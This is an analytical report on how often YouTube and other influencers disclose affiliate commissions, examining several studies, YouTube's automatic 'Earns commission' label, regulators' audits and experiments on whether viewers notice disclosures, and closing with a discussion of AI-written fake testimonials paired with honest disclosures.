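| Videos after 2018 vs. before | +9.0 | −15.8 |
| Affiliate programs with disclosure guidance vs. without | +11.1 (interval 1.5 to 21.2) | −3.5 (interval −19.7 to 13.6) |
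| YouTube Shopping videos vs. ordinary videos | +44.7 (interval 41.0 to 48.3) | −44.8 (interval −48.7 to −40.6) |

Clear compliance rose from 5.5% before 2018 to 14.5% afterward. Sun and colleagues use this rise as a rough measure of regulators' effect, since the FTC stepped up enforcement around 2018. But affiliate programs and YouTube's policies were changing too, so the FTC's effect may be smaller than the rise suggests. The improvement seems to have stalled. Among the Reddit and random videos, clear compliance was 13.6% from August 2020 to December 2023 and 12.9% in 2024, even though the FTC clarified in July 2023 what "clear and conspicuous" means.

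To test the effect of guidance, the researchers compared videos from the 30 most common affiliate programs, half of which published advice on disclosure and half of which apparently did not. They balanced the two groups of videos by category, channel size and source. Clear disclosures were more common with guidance, but about two-thirds of the increase came from videos that would otherwise have been only possibly compliant. There is little evidence that guidance persuades creators who disclose nothing to start.

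The 11-point result is also less certain than it looks. The endpoints of all the intervals for guidance are whole multiples of 1/66, so the balanced sample probably contained only about 66 videos on each side. Programs that publish guidance may also differ in other ways, such as suspending commissions or closing the accounts of affiliates who don't disclose. The study could not observe those measures, so it can't separate the effect of guidance from that of a threat to withhold commissions.

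### What the 45-point gap measures

When a creator tags a product through YouTube Shopping, YouTube automatically adds the words "Earns commission". The study graded every such label as clearly compliant by definition, and that rule accounts for much of the 45-point gap.

In the Shopping sample, 61.9% of affiliate videos were clearly compliant. In 56.6% of the affiliate videos, the creator used only YouTube's tags, so those videos passed automatically. The remaining 5.3 points must have come from the other 43.4%, where creators put affiliate links in the description themselves. That means only about 12% of those videos clearly complied, the same rate as in the study as a whole. Creators in the Shopping sample apparently don't disclose their other links any better than other creators do.

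This is still a good argument for the label. The label works because it doesn't depend on the creator's honesty, memory or knowledge of the law. YouTube runs the program, so it knows which products earn a commission and can say so next to them. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the label to all affiliate links. In 22.1% of the affiliate videos in the Shopping sample, creators used YouTube's tags and also added their own affiliate links, so a broader label could make those videos compliant too.

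YouTube could find many of the other links as the researchers did, by following the redirects. It would sometimes label a link "Earns commission" by mistake, which would annoy an honest creator. But that does much less harm than deleting an honest customer's review, and is easier to correct.

The label may not meet the FTC's standard as clearly as the grading implies. A viewer who watches a ten-minute review without looking at the product tags may never see the label, and FTC staff want affiliates to disclose the commission in the video as well.

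### Checking the other figures

Sun and colleagues call their compliance figures an upper bound. Their software always opened the full description, whereas the FTC wants disclosures to be visible without a click. The classifier's errors also mostly raised the figures, because it sometimes mistook a line about a discount code for a disclosure but hardly ever missed a real one.

On the other hand, the researchers ignored anything creators said aloud or showed on screen. This is a defensible reading of the law, because a link in text needs a disclosure in text. But the researchers could have counted a video among the 54.2% with no disclosure even if its creator said, "I earn a commission on the links below." So the figures may overstate legal compliance and understate how many viewers learned of the commission.

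Spoken disclosures were probably rare, at least in the past. *Endorsements on Social Media* (Mathur, Narayanan and Chetty, 2018) checked 20 randomly chosen affiliate videos for disclosures in the videos themselves and found none. With a sample this small, there would have been about a 5% chance of finding none even if one affiliate video in seven had contained a disclosure.

The comparisons are also observational. YouTube chooses the videos on its Shopping tab, and creators who join its program may be more professional than others. This matters little for the automatic label, since YouTube adds it regardless of the creator. It matters more for the guidance result, where the difference was smaller and creators had to make the disclosures themselves.

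### Earlier counts and regulators' audits

Two earlier studies also found that most affiliates don't disclose, although their figures differ a lot. Mathur and colleagues collected random samples of YouTube videos and Pinterest pins (saved images with links) in 2017. *Across Platforms and Languages* (Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2024) studied 150 Dutch influencers on Instagram, YouTube and TikTok.

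| | Mathur and colleagues | Gui and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 516,000 videos and 2.1 million pins | 292,000 posts | 2 million videos |
| Posts with affiliate marketing | 0.67% of videos, 0.85% of pins | 4.8% | 7.35% |
| Affiliate posts with any disclosure | 10.5% of videos, 7.0% of pins | About 10% | About 46% |
| Affiliate posts with a good disclosure | 1.8% of videos, 2.4% of pins | Almost none | 12.2% |

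The growth of affiliate marketing can't explain most of the gap between the YouTube figures. Sun and colleagues found affiliate links in 5.3% of videos from before 2018, about eight times the rate Mathur and colleagues found in 2017. A random sample includes many obscure videos that nobody would share on Reddit, and Mathur and colleagues counted only link patterns that appeared at least 15 times. They also searched for disclosures only in English, though about a third of the affiliate videos had descriptions in other languages. If they counted those videos as undisclosed, the true disclosure rate for English videos would have been about 16%, still far below 46%.

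The Dutch influencers should have known the disclosure rules better than most, because they had all registered with the Dutch Media Authority, as large video creators have had to do since July 2022. The Dutch Advertising Code requires them to use the platform's disclosure setting and to put a recognized disclosure word at the beginning of the text, which Gui and colleagues took to mean the first five words. Hardly any affiliate posts met this standard. As in the YouTube study, the influencers with the most followers were not reliably the most compliant.

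Some of this apparent failure comes from the method. The posts go back as far as 2007, long before the registration requirement, and Gui and colleagues could see the platforms' disclosure settings only on Instagram. They also identified affiliate posts by wording instead of links, so they would have missed any that used none of the usual terms.

Regulators' audits are much smaller. From March 23 to April 8, 2026, Romania's consumer protection authority joined 20 other authorities in an international check of influencers. According to Curierul Național's *ANPC* (2026), the authority examined ten Romanian influencers and found that some had not labeled commercial content properly. Ten influencers are too few to estimate a national rate, and an authority may choose influencers it already suspects.

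In India, influencers accounted for 21% of advertising violations, according to Business Standard's *Datanomics* (2026), which used data from the advertising industry's self-regulator. This figure can't be compared with the 69.2% on YouTube because it is a share of the violations found, not of influencers. India's food regulator has responded by asking food influencers to take more care in vetting the brands they endorse.

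*Vil slå hardere ned på skjult reklame* (Hella, 2026) reports that Norway's consumer authority is also stepping up its search for hidden advertising, with possible fines of up to 25 million kroner. The authority believes that influencers use seemingly random everyday scenes to sell their own products without labeling them as ads. Sun and colleagues excluded links to creators' own merchandise, so their figures leave out this kind of hidden advertising. A fine that size is a serious threat to influencers who expect to be checked, but few will expect that when audits cover ten people at a time.

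### What viewers do with a disclosure

In a 2026 Australian survey cited by Kelly, 84% of respondents said it was important that influencers disclose advertising. Mathur and colleagues ran experiments with 1,791 people in the US that partly tested whether disclosures also change what people believe or buy.

Participants watched one of five YouTube videos or looked at one of five Pinterest pins, all with real affiliate links. They then saw the accompanying description. The researchers had added a disclosure to the top or bottom of some descriptions and left the others without one. Some disclosures explained the commission, while others only mentioned affiliate links or, on YouTube, asked people to support the channel. Finally, participants saw the product on the merchant's site and answered questions about the product and the creator.

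None of the disclosures had a detectable effect on YouTube. On Pinterest, about 60% of participants who saw no disclosure thought it likely that the creator had a relationship with the seller, compared with nearly 75% of those who saw the explanation. The explanation also lowered the share who thought the creator moderately or strongly favored the product, from about 75% to 50%. The "Affiliate link" disclosure had little effect.

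Description length probably explains the difference. The typical affiliate pin had a one-line description, while the typical affiliate video had 14 lines, so people could easily overlook the disclosure on YouTube. The researchers then showed participants the disclosure by itself and asked what it meant. About 95% understood the explanation on both platforms, but only 65% on YouTube and 50% on Pinterest understood "affiliate link". These results support the FTC's advice on wording and its warning that disclosing in a YouTube description isn't enough.

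The disclosures did not measurably change participants' opinions of the product on either platform, though on Pinterest they did change opinions of the creator. If the same is true when people actually shop, disclosing a commission loses affiliates few sales and protects few buyers. But the experiment measured impressions, not purchases, and it could have missed a fairly large effect. With the explanation at the top of a pin, the odds of a better impression of the product were 0.93 times the odds without a disclosure, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.40.

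Other research is mixed. Sun and colleagues cite some studies finding that open disclosure made influencers more credible, and others finding that it damaged trust in the influencer and the brand. They suggest that fear of a backlash may explain why the most popular creators disclose least. Gui and colleagues found that Instagram posts with proper disclosures often had more likes and comments than those with inadequate ones, but the pattern reversed for some of the largest accounts. Popular posts may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show that disclosure attracts an audience.

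The FTC has its own evidence that a prominent notice can fail to correct a false impression. It tested ads that paired customers' accounts of unusually good results with a clear statement such as "Results not typical". People still took the results as typical. The Guides therefore ask advertisers to state the typical result instead of adding a disclaimer.

### A disclosed commission on an invented endorsement

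A viewer who sees a commission disclosure knows why someone might exaggerate, but not whether that person exists, has used the product or means what they say.

Disclosure doesn't excuse paying for positive reviews, and the FTC takes the same view of paid rankings. If a website ranks headphones by how much the manufacturers pay, disclosing the payments doesn't make the ranking honest. But a site that ranks headphones on their merits and earns affiliate commissions only has to disclose the commissions.

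No disclosure can excuse an invented customer. But if the description under an AI testimonial said "I earn a commission on purchases through this link", the video would have counted as clearly compliant in the YouTube study. The study set out to measure disclosure, so a rise in compliance could accompany a rise in fake endorsements.

AI makes that combination more likely. The same software that writes 75 scripts can add a correctly worded disclosure to each one with no extra work, while a human creator has to know the rule and remember it. If the studies that found a gain in credibility are right, an affiliate might use an honest disclosure of the commission to make an invented customer more convincing.

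Affiliates can mix an honest disclosure with a false endorsement without AI. The notice that Legacy Learning suggested to its affiliates already included both an admission of payment and a promise of independence.
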